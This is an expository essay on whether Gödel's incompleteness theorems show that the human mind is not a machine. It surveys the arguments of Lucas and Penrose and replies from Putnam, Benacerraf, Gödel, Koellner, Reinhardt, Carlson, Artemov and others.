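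People who believe that the machine runs forever believe it because they trust ZF. BusyBeaverWiki also lists a 493-state machine for ZFC plus a strong axiom about infinite sets, which asserts that there are arbitrarily large "subtle cardinals". Someone might reasonably be more confident that the first machine never halts than that the second never does. This difference would come from their views on set theory, since nothing visible in the two tables supports it.

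The first case would be settled by knowing BB(215), the largest number of steps that any 215-state machine takes before halting. Anyone who knew this number could in principle run the ZF machine for that many steps, and if it hadn't halted by then, ZF would be consistent. For the same reason, ZF can't prove what the number is unless ZF is inconsistent. A person who claims to know it therefore needs some source of knowledge beyond ZF, and Gödel's theorem doesn't provide one.

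### Systems that turned out to be inconsistent

Able logicians have misjudged consistency before. Gottlob Frege published the first volume of his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* in 1893, aiming to derive arithmetic from pure logic. One of his axioms in effect provided a set for every property. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set would be a member of itself exactly if it were not, so Frege's system was inconsistent.

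Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel in a letter of July 1932 that the incompleteness theorems would not apply to his own new system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser later proved the system inconsistent, so Church was right only in the sense that an inconsistent system is not incomplete. Rosser also found a contradiction in the system of W. V. Quine's *Mathematical Logic* (1940) two years after the book appeared.

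If someone in 1900 had known Gödel's method and applied Lucas's argument to Frege's system, they would have wrongly declared its Gödel sentence true. They would presumably have felt as sure as Lucas did about the systems of his own day.

People found these errors fairly quickly, as a defender of Lucas might point out, but finding a contradiction is easier than showing that a system is consistent. A long enough search through an inconsistent system's theorems will turn up a contradiction, whereas no such search can show consistency.

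### Lucas's grounds for consistency

In his 1990 talk, Lucas tried to put the burden of vouching for a proposed machine's consistency on the mechanist. If the mechanist can't vouch for it, he said, nobody needs to take the machine seriously as a model of the mind. If the mechanist does, Lucas can use that assurance to conclude that the machine's Gödel sentence is true.

This works against a mechanist who claims to know with mathematical certainty that the machine is consistent and that it matches the mind. Raatikainen grants that Gödel's theorem refutes that position, but calls the result a "rather minute victory" because few mechanists need to hold it. A mechanist might think that a certain machine is probably consistent, on the same sort of evidence people have that ZFC is consistent. Lucas would then learn only that the Gödel sentence is probably true, but his argument needs a proof. And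 a machine can be consistent and match a mind even if nobody can vouch for either.

Lucas also argued that people can establish a system's consistency from outside it. In 1961 he saw "no objection to going outside the system" and arguing informally. His best example is Gerhard Gentzen's proof that PA is consistent.

Gentzen's proof assigns every derivation in PA an ordinal from a well-ordering of length ε₀ (epsilon-zero). This is the first length beyond ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and every later term in the series. A program can still compare any two positions in the ordering. Gentzen gave a mechanical procedure that turns any derivation of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If PA were inconsistent, we could repeat this procedure forever, and the ordinals would keep getting smaller. A well-ordering allows no such endless descent, so PA is consistent.

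Apart from that last principle, the proof needs only elementary arithmetic. The principle can be proved in PA for each step in the series separately, but not for ε₀. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that even constructivists who doubt full set theory can accept limited cases of such reasoning, so the proof may well give someone better grounds for trusting PA.

Lucas is right, then, that people can have good reasons for believing Con(PA) that aren't available in PA. But a program can also use Gentzen's principle and print Con(PA). To assert the Gödel sentence of the larger system that includes this principle, we would need grounds for trusting that system too. Lucas admitted that one can also question the consistency of the wider principles. The Internet Encyclopedia adds that a person can step outside PA, but it isn't clear how anyone could step outside all of their own reasoning.

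Lucas believed that such informal arguments could never be completely formalised. Raatikainen replies that if the arguments fall short of mathematical certainty, they are compatible with mechanism. If they are as certain as proofs, then Lucas is claiming that people can use axioms that cannot, even in principle, be written down as part of a formal system. If true, this would refute mechanism without Gödel's theorem, but Lucas would have to give some reason to believe it.

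A. Hutton argued that there is always some chance that we are inconsistent, and that to deny this is to claim infallibility. Lucas replied in 1976 with an argument in the spirit of Immanuel Kant. He suggested that we may have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all, much as we assume that nature is uniform.

Even if Lucas is right that we can't reason without assuming that we are consistent, the assumption may still be false. Frege had to assume that his reasoning was consistent, but his system turned out to be inconsistent. The assumption is also risky as a premise in a proof if people are equivalent to a formal system with enough arithmetic, because by the second theorem any such system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Lucas could answer that people are not formal systems, but that is the conclusion he is arguing for.

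### Inconsistent reasoners

Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. In that case, the theorem would not apply to them, because it only limits consistent systems. Lucas answered that our contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies". When people notice they have contradicted themselves, they usually withdraw something. An inconsistent machine, he thought, would affirm both halves of the contradiction and, since everything follows from a contradiction, everything else as well, which people don't do.

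Lucas has described one kind of inconsistent machine, and a mechanist can propose others, such as a program that withdraws statements when it detects a contradiction. People correct only the contradictions they notice, so their remaining beliefs may still be inconsistent. Lucas himself mentioned in 1990 that an inconsistency might lie so deep that nobody ever uses it to infer anything.

Some machines could contain an open contradiction and still not affirm everything. The usual way to derive any statement B from a contradiction is to infer "A or B" from A, then combine this with "not A" to infer B. Paraconsistent logics block this derivation, usually by rejecting the second step. If A is both true and false, then "A or B" and "not A" can both be true even when B is false. So a reasoner who follows such a logic can hold contradictory beliefs about sets without concluding that every statement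 is true.

Some paraconsistent theories include every truth of ordinary arithmetic, and a program can list their theorems. To build one, we can pick an enormous number N and treat N and all larger numbers as a single object that both is and is not identical to itself. The theory then contains both N = N + 1 and its negation, but it doesn't contain 0 = 1. Because the theory deals with only finitely many objects, a program can work out which sentences belong to it. These include both the theory's own Gödel sentence and the negation of that sentence.

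Nobody believes that N = N + 1, so this theory is a poor model of a mathematician. But the theory still means that Lucas can't infer that people are consistent from the fact that they don't believe everything.

Raatikainen thinks the debate about human consistency misses the point. The question is what people can prove with mathematical certainty, and we might define this so that only truths count. Ordinary mistakes would then be irrelevant, and human mathematical knowledge would be consistent by definition. This would answer the objection that people are inconsistent, but a person would still need to know whether a given F is consistent before asserting G(F).

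Krajewski describes a conflict between the two criticisms, since one allows that we are consistent machines without knowing it and the other that we are inconsistent machines. Krajewski holds that Lucas's argument fails whether or not we are consistent, so a supporter of Lucas can't defend it by pointing out that the critics disagree.

### Whiteley's sentence

In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley tried to show that Lucas has a limitation similar to the one he attributes to machines. He offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it and it is true, he is inconsistent. If he is consistent, he can't assert it, so it is true. Other people can consistently assert it, but Lucas can't, and no one would conclude from this that he lacks a mind.

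Douglas Hofstadter made a similar point in 1981, claiming that we would not even believe such a sentence about ourselves. J. E. Martin and K. H. Engleman defended Lucas against Hofstadter in 1990. One possible defence is that Lucas can state the same fact in other words, such as "Whiteley's sentence is true". Rewording G(F) does not help a formal system F, because if F proves any sentence that it can also prove equivalent to G(F), then it proves G(F) and is therefore inconsistent. It is unclear whether rewording helps Lucas either, since he can presumably see that his new sentence commits him to the old one.

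The comparison has a weakness, because G(F) is a statement about whole numbers with an exact meaning, while Whiteley's sentence depends on what it means for a person to assert something "consistently", which nobody has defined. His sentence therefore doesn't establish that there is an arithmetical truth Lucas can't recognise. But it does cast doubt on a step in Lucas's argument, because it is an example of something that one speaker can't assert and others can see to be true, although all of them have minds.

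### Can PA verify its own consistency?

Putnam and Lucas assume that a consistent machine can't establish its own consistency. Artemov disputes this in *Provability of Consistency* (2026). He accepts Gödel's second theorem but denies that the sentence Con(PA) faithfully expresses the claim that PA is consistent.

Con(PA) is a single sentence about all numbers. Artemov replaces it with an infinite list of sentences: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, and so on. It was already known that if PA is consistent, it can prove each of these by calculation. Artemov's contribution is what he calls a selector proof. It consists of a program s, which takes a number x and writes out a PA proof of the sentence about x, and a single PA proof that s always succeeds.

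The program uses formulas of arithmetic that define truth for sentences up to a given level of complexity. There is such a formula for each level, though none defines truth for all arithmetical sentences. Given a number that codes a derivation, the program checks how complex the derivation's formulas are and picks a suitable truth formula. It then writes out a PA proof that the axioms in the derivation are true and that the rules preserve truth. Since 0 = 1 is false, the derivation doesn't end with it.

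PA can verify that this works for every derivation. Compare:

PA proves: for every x, s(x) is a PA proof that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1.

PA does not prove, if it is consistent: for every x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 1.

PA would need the principle that what it proves about each x is true to get from the first statement to the second, and it can't prove that principle in general. It can take this step if all the proofs that s produces use the same finite set of axioms. Artemov's program needs more and more of PA's axioms as the derivations become more complex, so Gödel's theorem doesn't rule it out.

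Artemov prefers the list because PA's axioms also hold in unintended structures, which contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these structures Con(PA) is false, because one of the extra numbers counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1. No actual proof has such a code, so Artemov argues that Con(PA) requires more than consistency. But in an unintended structure, any general statement about numbers also covers the extra ones. This includes Goldbach's conjecture, and mathematicians still regard the usual formula as a correct statement of it. On the ordinary interpretation, Con(PA) is true if and only if PA is consistent.

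Artemov himself raises another objection, that a selector can be trivial. A program could check whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the program writes out the calculation that shows this. If it does, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, so the program derives the desired sentence from the contradiction. PA can verify that this program always succeeds too, but that gives us no reason to think PA is consistent. Artemov therefore also requires an informal proof that makes mathematical sense, and says that his own selector comes from one. He adds that the traditional approach needs a similar judgement to exclude consistency sentences based on Rosser's trick. This is a fair point, but his requirement still means that the formal part of the proof is not enough to establish consistency.

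His own method has the same limitation. Let T be PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. T has a selector proof of its own consistency, but it also proves ¬Con(T). Even an inconsistent theory, formed by adding to PA an axiom that contradicts it, has a selector proof of its consistency. So a selector proof gives us reason to believe a theory is consistent only if we already trust the axioms the proof uses. A person who trusts the axioms of PA has just as good a reason to accept Con(PA).

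Artemov claims that his result undercuts the argument of Lucas and Penrose, because machines are no longer barred from verifying their own consistency. The result does count against a loose version of the argument, on which no machine can do this. But selector proofs don't give PA any new theorems, so PA still doesn't prove G(PA), the sentence that Lucas said he could see to be true. Artemov also reports that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA plus Con(PA). People who accept Con(PA) presumably think that this system is consistent, so Lucas could restate his argument in Artemov's terms. He would then have to explain how he knows that Con(PA) is true, just as Putnam had asked him to explain how he knows that Con(F) is true for any system F.

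## Could a mind be a machine that cannot know its own program?

Lucas's game works only if the mechanist names a machine. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, Benacerraf (2003) argued that a person might be a machine and yet be unable to find out which one.

Benacerraf's wider point is that a theorem yields a philosophical conclusion only when combined with a philosophical premise. He illustrates this with a joke attributed to the mathematician André Weil, that God exists because mathematics is consistent, and the Devil exists because we can't prove it. Gödel's second theorem supports the part about proof only if proving something means deriving it in one particular formal system, and Gödel did not show that it does. Benacerraf rebuilt Lucas's argument step by step to find out which premises it needs.

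### Three assumptions about a program

Let S be the set of everything a mathematician can prove, and let S* be everything that follows logically from S. Benacerraf assumes, as Lucas has to, that she can prove only truths. What follows logically from truths is also true, so S* is consistent. She can follow this reasoning herself, so she can prove that S* is consistent. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's second theorem, because the theorem applies only to formal systems and S* may not be one.

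Now suppose that there is a formal system W, whose program she has in front of her, and that three things hold:

- She can prove that W contains Robinson arithmetic (Q).
- She can prove that everything W proves belongs to S*.
- W proves everything in S*.

She can prove that S* is consistent and that all of W's theorems belong to S*, so she can prove that W is consistent. Because she has W's program and knows that W contains arithmetic, she can express this as the arithmetical sentence Con(W). Con(W) therefore belongs to S*, and by the third assumption W proves it. By the second theorem, W is then inconsistent. But W must be consistent, because all of its theorems belong to S*, which is consistent. So the three assumptions can't all be true of any program.

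Lucas would reject the third assumption for every program, since he thinks a mind can prove more than any machine. Benacerraf points out that the contradiction doesn't force this choice, because the third assumption may be true of some program while the mathematician cannot prove one of the first two. She may be a Turing machine whose program is so complex that she cannot work out what it is.

The argument depends on how she is given the program. If someone handed her a perfect copy of herself in a sealed box, she could watch its output for as long as she liked without learning its program, so she couldn't write down its Gödel sentence. Reading the program would not be enough, because she would still have to prove that the system contains arithmetic and proves nothing that she can't. The contradiction arises even if she doesn't recognise the program as her own, so the same limit applies to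 any other machine with the same output.

Benacerraf reports that someone who heard this result concluded that psychology is impossible, and he declines to take sides. That conclusion seems too strong, because the argument limits only what the mathematician can *prove* about a program. If neuroscientists worked out her program from a scan of her brain, she could have excellent evidence that it was hers and that it was consistent, of the kind people have for any other scientific claim. This leads to no contradiction, because S contains only what she can prove.

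### Lucas's replies

In his 1990 talk, Lucas granted that a machine representing a mind would be enormously complicated, and that its Gödel sentence might be too hard for any one person to calculate. But he argued that other mathematicians could point out the sentence to him, and that he would not have to take its truth on their authority, as he would with a report of some event. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he added in 1996 that computers could help too.

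Such help would be enough if the only difficulty were the length of the calculation, since a computer can construct a program's Gödel sentence by a routine procedure. But the helpers would first need the program, and someone would still have to establish that the system is consistent. If Lucas relies on his colleagues for that too, the mechanist can propose that some machine matches the whole group, and Benacerraf's argument then applies to what the group can prove.

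Lucas had replied to Benacerraf more directly in 1968. In *Satan stultified*, Lucas (2003) complains that a mechanist who never specifies the machine has said nothing. When the mechanist tells Lucas that he is a machine, Lucas asks which one, and the mechanist answers that Lucas is himself. Lucas thinks mechanism is worrying only if someone could, at least in principle, know his program and predict what he will do.

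But a claim that something exists can be informative without identifying it. "Someone in this room took the money" may be true and important even though it doesn't name the thief. The mechanist claims that some program lists everything an idealised mind could prove, and Lucas concludes that no program does. If the mechanist's claim were empty, Lucas's denial of it would be empty too.

Lucas also accuses Benacerraf's mechanist of ω-inconsistency, which here means claiming that some number fits while ruling out every number in turn. According to Lucas, the mechanist holds that some program matches him, even though for each particular program there is an argument that it doesn't. This would be a serious problem if there were such an argument for every program, but there is one only for the programs about which Lucas can prove Benacerraf's first two assumptions. Lucas replies that if those assumptions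 are true of a program, he can check them and so come to know that they are. That is the point in dispute, because a long and obscure program may produce nothing false without anyone being able to prove it.

In his most interesting reply, Lucas supposes that he is the machine whose formal system is T. He argues that T must then be consistent, because he is, and that G(T) is therefore true. He says he can see that this follows, although T can't prove G(T). Putnam would object that T may be consistent without Lucas being able to see that G(T) is true. Lucas answers that he could never say this about himself, because once he says "T is consistent", he is in a position to see that G(T) is true.

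Lucas is right that he can't sensibly say it, but it may still be true. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is absurd to assert, though it is often true of people who haven't noticed the rain. Lucas also hasn't established G(T), because he is only supposing that T is consistent. Without that supposition, he is left with "if T is consistent, then G(T)", which T also proves.

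Benacerraf and Lucas also disagree about the word "prove". Lucas can't derive G(T) in T any more than the machine can, so if he can prove it, "prove" must mean something other than "derive in T". Benacerraf thinks Lucas needs a notion of *absolute* provability, which covers whatever a person can establish by any legitimate means, and complains that Lucas never sets out its properties. Lucas replied that he had deliberately avoided the word and spoken of what he could "produce as true". He added that nobody can define truth precisely enough to apply the definition mechanically. Even if that is so, it is hard to tell what follows from the claim that people can produce certain sentences as true without some stated properties.

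### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself had worked with absolute provability in a lecture in 1951, which appeared in print only in 1995, after his death. Koellner, in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, restates the lecture's argument with three sets of sentences:

- F contains the sentences that a given formal system proves.
- K contains the sentences that are absolutely provable, or in other words those that an idealised mind could prove.
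- T contains the sentences that are true.

Gödel made three claims about them. The first is that if every sentence in F is true, then F leaves out some truths, such as Con(F). This follows from the incompleteness theorems and doesn't involve K.

The second is that if it is *absolutely provable* that every sentence in F is true, then K contains something that F lacks. Anyone who can prove that a system is sound can also prove that it is consistent, but the system can't prove its own consistency. So nobody can consistently say of a particular system, "I see with mathematical certainty that these axioms and rules are correct, and they contain all of mathematics."

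Gödel noticed that this leaves open whether some system produces exactly K. If one does, we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produces is correct. The human mind would then be equivalent to a finite machine that can't fully understand its own workings, and Gödel added that it would mistake this inability for inexhaustibility. Such a machine might keep accepting stronger systems, find no last one, and conclude that no machine could do what it does. Lucas's experience of going one step beyond any system he is shown is therefore compatible with his being a machine.

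The third claim, the disjunction, is that either no formal system produces exactly K, so that the mind surpasses every finite machine, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. The short proof assumes that everything in K is true. Suppose the first half is false, so K = F for some formal system F.

1. Everything in K is true, so everything in F is true.
2. By the first incompleteness theorem, some true sentence A is not in F.
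3. Since K = F, A is not in K.
4. The negation of A is false, so it is not in K either.

So A is true, and an idealised mind could neither prove nor refute it. One such sentence would be Con(F), which expresses the consistency of the mind's own system. Gödel stated the second half in terms of diophantine problems, which concern whole-number solutions of equations such as x² + y² = z². He also pointed out that both halves may be true, so a mind could surpass every machine and still be unable to solve some problems.

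### What Gödel believed

Gödel agreed with Lucas that the mind is not a machine. He argued that either this is true or some problems are absolutely unsolvable, and he rejected the second possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this rejection to a somewhat Kantian conviction that human reason would be fatally irrational if it asked questions it could not answer.

Gödel didn't claim to have proved this, because the incompleteness theorems do not exclude absolutely unsolvable problems. He told the logician Hao Wang, who recorded their conversations, that the theorems do not rule out a theorem-proving computer equivalent to mathematical intuition, though he considered this highly unlikely for other reasons. If such a computer existed, either we would not know its exact specification or we would not know that it works correctly. He expected a proof to become possible one day,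 but it would require solving the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as the concept of truth, which leads to the sentence "this sentence is false".

This also explains why Gödel was unhappy with Nagel and Newman's popular version of the argument. They presented their conclusion as a result of the theorem, but he thought it followed only with a further premise. Cheng (2019) notes in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* that Gödel criticised their argument before Putnam did.

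Gödel thought that each half of the disjunction was "very decidedly opposed to materialist philosophy". He argued that if the mind surpasses every finite machine, the brain alone can't account for it, because the brain seems to be such a machine, built from a finite number of neurons. If there are unsolvable problems, he argued, mathematics can't be merely our own creation, because a creator necessarily knows all the properties of what he creates.

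Both steps need premises that are easier to doubt than the disjunction. The first assumes that a brain works like a finite machine, which is a claim about biology and physics. The second needs the premise about creators, and chess seems to be a counterexample, because the people who invented its rules did not know whether White can always force a win. Koellner vindicates the disjunction but sets these further conclusions aside in his first paper.

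### Arithmetic with a knowability operator

Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". Whether it is one depends on what we may assume about K, which has no agreed definition. Logicians including John Myhill, William Reinhardt and Stewart Shapiro addressed this by writing axioms for absolute provability, much as Peano's axioms describe numbers without defining them.

The resulting system, *epistemic arithmetic*, or EA, adds an operator K to the language of PA. If A is a sentence, then K(A) is a sentence too, and it means "it is knowable that A", in the sense that an idealised mind could prove A. The axioms for K are:

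1. K(A), whenever A is a truth of elementary logic.
2. If K(A → B) and K(A), then K(B).
3. If K(A), then A.
4. If K(A), then K(K(A)).

The idealised mind knows all of elementary logic, draws every conclusion that follows from what it knows, never errs, and, whenever it knows something, knows that it knows it. EA also includes the axioms of PA, with induction extended to properties that involve K, and, for each of its axioms, the statement that the axiom is knowable. The idealised mind therefore knows that whatever it knows is true.

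K has to be an operator attached to a sentence, because treating it as a property of the sentence's code number leads to a contradiction. If K were such a property, Gödel's method would yield a sentence D that is equivalent to "D is not knowable". If D were knowable, it would be true, and so not knowable. Therefore D is not knowable. But this proves D from principles that we know, so D is knowable after all. Benacerraf described this contradiction in an appendix and worried that it might undermine even the modest result he had rescued from Lucas's argument. EA avoids the contradiction because Gödel's method works on properties of numbers, so it can't produce D when K is an operator. EA still allows a version of Benacerraf's result.

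Gödel's disjunction makes a claim about *all* knowable sentences, which we can't express directly with the operator. A larger system called EAT therefore adds a predicate for truth. It applies only to sentences that do not themselves contain the word "true", which avoids the paradoxes. Its axioms are uncontroversial. One is that "A or B" is true if and only if A is true or B is true.

Reinhardt showed in 1986 that EAT proves Gödel's disjunction. Koellner concludes that Gödel was right, in a sense, to call the disjunction mathematically established. The qualification matters because the proof depends on EAT's axioms, which describe a mind that no actual person has.

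### Knowing that one is a machine and knowing which

The same axioms allow an exact comparison of three forms of mechanism. Suppose we number all formal systems F₁, F₂ and so on, and let "K = Fₑ" mean that Fₑ proves exactly the knowable arithmetical sentences. The symbol ∃e means "there is a number e such that".

| Claim | In symbols | Status in EAT | Who showed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am some machine. | ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Consistent with the axioms | William Reinhardt |
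| It is knowable that I am some machine. | K ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Consistent with the axioms | Timothy Carlson |
| For some particular machine, it is knowable that I am that machine. | ∃e K (K = Fₑ) | Refutable from the axioms | William Reinhardt |

The last two claims differ only in whether K stands before or after "there is a number e". Someone can know that one of a million lottery tickets will win without knowing which one.

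To see why the axioms refute the third claim, suppose that it is knowable that K = Fₑ for some particular number e.

1. It is then knowable that if Fₑ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 is knowable.
2. It is also knowable that if 0 = 1 is knowable, then 0 = 1, because the mind knows that whatever it knows is true.
3. It is knowable that 0 is not equal to 1. So it is knowable that Fₑ does not prove 0 = 1, which is Con(Fₑ).
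4. Since Fₑ proves everything arithmetical that is knowable, it proves Con(Fₑ). By Gödel's second theorem, Fₑ is inconsistent, so it proves 0 = 1.
5. Then 0 = 1 is knowable and therefore true, which is absurd.

If the mind knows only that it is *some* machine, this reasoning stops at the third step. The mind can still conclude that its system is consistent, whichever system that is. But the second theorem prevents Fₑ from proving a specific arithmetical sentence, Con(Fₑ), which contains the actual number e. A mind that doesn't know e can't identify that sentence, so no contradiction follows. Benacerraf had drawn the same distinction between a general statement that W is consistent and an arithmetical sentence with W's program coded into it.

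Reinhardt conjectured that the second claim is consistent with the axioms, and Carlson proved it in 2000. Lucas might have objected that a machine could perhaps match a mind, but only as long as the mind never suspected it. Carlson's result answers this objection by showing that, as far as these axioms go, a mind could know for certain that it is a machine.

The distinction also helps answer Lucas's charge of ω-inconsistency. For each number e, the axioms refute the claim that K = Fₑ is *knowable*. Lucas would need them to refute K = Fₑ itself for every e, and they do not. Koellner suspects that people have mistaken an argument against knowing which machine one is for an argument against being a machine.

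The limit on self-knowledge would also apply to a mind that is not a machine. Reinhardt proved a more general theorem about any set F that we can define in the language of EA, whether or not a program could list it. Suppose that for every sentence A, it is knowable that if A is in F, then A is true. By Gödel's method, there is a sentence B equivalent to "B is not in F". If B were in F, it would be true, so it would not be in F. So B is not in F, which makes B true. Every step is knowable, so B is knowable, but F does not contain it. Even a mind that surpassed every machine therefore could not define, in this language, a set that it knows to be free of error and that contains everything it can know.

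### What the axioms leave open

Since "I am some machine" is consistent with EAT, no valid argument from the axioms of EAT can show that the mind is not a machine. Koellner deliberately chose strong axioms, because granting the idealised mind more powers should make it easier to show that it surpasses every machine, but even these powers are not enough. This result goes further than the usual criticisms of Lucas, which find a gap in his argument and leave open whether someone could fill it. Anyone who wants to fill it must now add an assumption or use a different framework.

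Koellner says that EAT "would seem" to cover everything that Lucas and the early Penrose assume. He hedges because neither states all his assumptions. An anti-mechanist could, for instance, add the axiom that whenever a formal system is consistent, an idealised mind can know that it is. Actual people can't do this, but Lucas could say that only limited time and memory stop them. The axiom would immediately imply that the mind is not a machine. But it gives the mind an oracle for consistency, and a mechanist has no more reason than Raatikainen to accept one.

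The axioms are compatible with a mind that is a Turing machine and also with one that can solve every arithmetical problem, so the consistency results are no evidence that the mind is a machine. The axioms still hold if we read "it is knowable that A" as "A". Every truth of arithmetic is then knowable, and no machine can list those truths. Choosing between the two kinds of mind would take some further fact about what people can come to know. Gödel thought his confidence in human reason gave him grounds to choose, but he did not present it as a theorem.

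### A machine that knows its own code

The refutation of "it is knowable that I am this particular machine" assumes that the mind knows its own knowledge to be true. The logician Samuel Alexander showed that the conclusion doesn't follow without this assumption, by constructing a machine that knows its own code but does not know that whatever it knows is true. Here, a machine "knows" a sentence if it produces the sentence, what it produces is true, and its output obeys axioms like those above, whether or not the machine is aware of anything.

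PA is a simpler example of the same trade-off. Suppose that PA is sound, and read "it is knowable that A" as "PA proves A". Everything knowable in this sense is true. PA can describe the program that lists its theorems, and it proves that this program lists exactly what is knowable. But PA does not prove "if 0 = 1 is knowable, then 0 = 1", because that amounts to Con(PA). Alexander's machine does something similar in a richer language that contains the operator K itself.

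So "a machine can't know its own program" overstates these results. A sound machine can have a complete and correct description of itself, provided that it can't also prove that everything it knows is true. That doesn't seem strange for a person, since many careful people would say they know a great deal of mathematics but can't prove that nothing they count as known will turn out to be wrong. Gödel told Wang that one might not know either the computer's specification or its correctness. Carlson's result describes a mind that lacks the specification, and Alexander's describes one that lacks the proof of correctness.

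### Doubts about the idealised mind

All of this concerns an idealised mind, and it isn't clear that this is a definite thing. No person could satisfy even the first axiom for K, because, as Koellner points out, most truths of elementary logic contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. He accepts the axiom for the sake of argument but says he is sceptical of the terms of the whole debate. He compares entering it to entering Kafka's castle, where everything proceeds rationally once one accepts an implausible scenario. He also notes that people disagree about how ideal the idealised mind should be.

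Without the idealisation, Gödel's theorem does not distinguish people from machines. The philosopher David Boyer pointed out that any person produces only finitely many sentences in a lifetime, and a machine could reproduce them all. According to Lucas, William Hanson objected that some theorems of arithmetic may have only proofs too long or complex for a given person to produce. Lucas again appealed to what a living person could still do. He agreed with Wang that this sense of infinite potential is hard to capture, but thought it an essential part of our concept of a mind.

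David Coder objected that many people can't understand Gödel's theorem at all, so Lucas had shown at most that a few competent logicians are not machines. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas answered that it is just more obvious that logicians are not machines. This is plausible if logicians differ from other people only in training. But the argument is then about what people could do under conditions very different from their own, and we need some way to decide what those conditions may include.

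The answer may depend entirely on how we idealise the mind. If we assume that a brain's workings are computable, and imagine it working in the same way with unlimited time and memory, the result is a Turing machine by construction. If we instead imagine a mathematician who also gains whatever new insights she needs to settle each new question, she may surpass every machine, but only because we included those insights in the description. We learn nothing about actual people from either thought experiment beyond what we assumed at the start.

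Gödel's disjunction assumes that everything in K is true. Since people make mistakes, one natural way to define K is to take what a person would assert and delete the errors. But deleting the errors from a machine's output can leave a set that no machine could list. The simplest case is a program that prints every sentence of arithmetic, true or false. If we delete the false ones, all the truths of arithmetic remain, and by Gödel's first theorem no program lists exactly those. On this definition of K, the first half of the disjunction would be true of a trivial program. So even if someone proved that K surpasses every machine, the person whose errors we deleted might still be a machine.

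## Does Penrose's second argument avoid these objections?

Gödel and Benacerraf had left open the possibility that a mathematician is a sound machine but cannot find this out. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to rule this out. He first argued that mathematicians do not use an algorithm they could know to be sound, which still allows them to be machines. He then gave two arguments against their being machines whose soundness nobody could know.

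The simpler argument is that we would see that such a machine's axioms are true and its rules valid, because we would hardly rely on rules we find dubious. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replied that the machine might be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no. Some system of axioms and rules has the same output, but its rules may be as complicated as the brain, and then nobody could see that they are valid. Penrose (1996) answered that he had only meant to show that a machine like this is far-fetched. He complained that only Chalmers, of the nine commentators he was replying to, had discussed the argument he considered central.

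### Supposing that one is F

Let "I am F" mean that the formal system F proves exactly what I could ever establish by unassailable mathematical reasoning. Penrose's second argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so on this supposition F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On the supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
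4. F′ is therefore consistent, so its Gödel sentence G(F′) is true and F′ does not prove it.
5. I have now derived G(F′) from the supposition, so I have established "if I am F, then G(F′)".
6. On the supposition, F proves everything I can establish, including this conditional. F′ also has the axiom "I am F", so F′ proves G(F′).
7. This contradicts step 4, so I am not F.
8. The same reasoning works for any other formal system, so I am not a machine.

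Lucas had to judge whether a given machine was consistent, and Putnam objected that he probably couldn't. Penrose instead infers the soundness of the formal system F from the supposition that he is F and from what he knows about himself, so he doesn't have to inspect F, however complicated it is.

Penrose also doesn't have to know that he is F. Chalmers's summary of the argument assumed that he does, so it concluded only that nobody can know which machine they are. The axioms of epistemic arithmetic already imply something similar. Penrose insisted that he only needed to suppose "I am F", and that his conclusion was therefore stronger. If he is right, he has refuted the claim "I am some machine". Those axioms cannot refute that claim, so his argument must use something they leave out.

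Penrose used robots in his argument to avoid relying on an unknowable program. Training and simulated evolution might make a robot's program too complicated for anyone to understand, but people would still know the procedures that produced it. They could in principle use those procedures to work out a formal system for everything the robots regard as unassailable.

Chalmers found none of the obvious flaws of earlier versions in Penrose's second argument, though he said it seems to reach its conclusion "as if by magic". Cheng calls it the most sophisticated and promising argument of its kind.

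### Are mathematicians sound?

Step 2 combines two claims that McCullough separated in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (1995). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out that Penrose needs both that whatever competent mathematicians consider unassailably true is true, and that this fact is itself unassailable. McCullough had a "more relaxed attitude" to the possibility that his own reasoning was unsound, so he found the argument less convincing.

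McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, disputed the claim that mathematicians are sound. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that it was invalid. McDermott concluded that the set of claims the mathematical community endorses is probably inconsistent at any given time.

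Kempe's theorem was true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed in 1976, so the false belief was about a step in his proof. Frege's inconsistent axioms are a clearer example of a careful logician being certain of something false.

Penrose had anticipated such cases. He distinguished correctable mistakes from unassailable beliefs, which his imaginary robots mark with a star, and applied the argument only to the starred beliefs. McDermott asked what the star would correspond to in practice. Publication in a good journal is not enough, even after a hundred years without challenge, because some errors last longer. If "unassailable" means provable in some formal system, a program can list the unassailable statements, which Penrose denies. If it means that the believer feels certain, an unassailable belief can still be false.

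In his reply, Penrose appealed to an impersonal standard of correct proof, which mathematicians can recognise given enough time. He noted that Kempe's failed attempt to prove the four-colour theorem supplied an important ingredient of the 1976 proof, and warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, science would collapse with it. He granted that it might not seem unreasonable for mathematicians to be machines while the ideal they aim at is beyond any machine, but asked how a machine could then get closer to that ideal.

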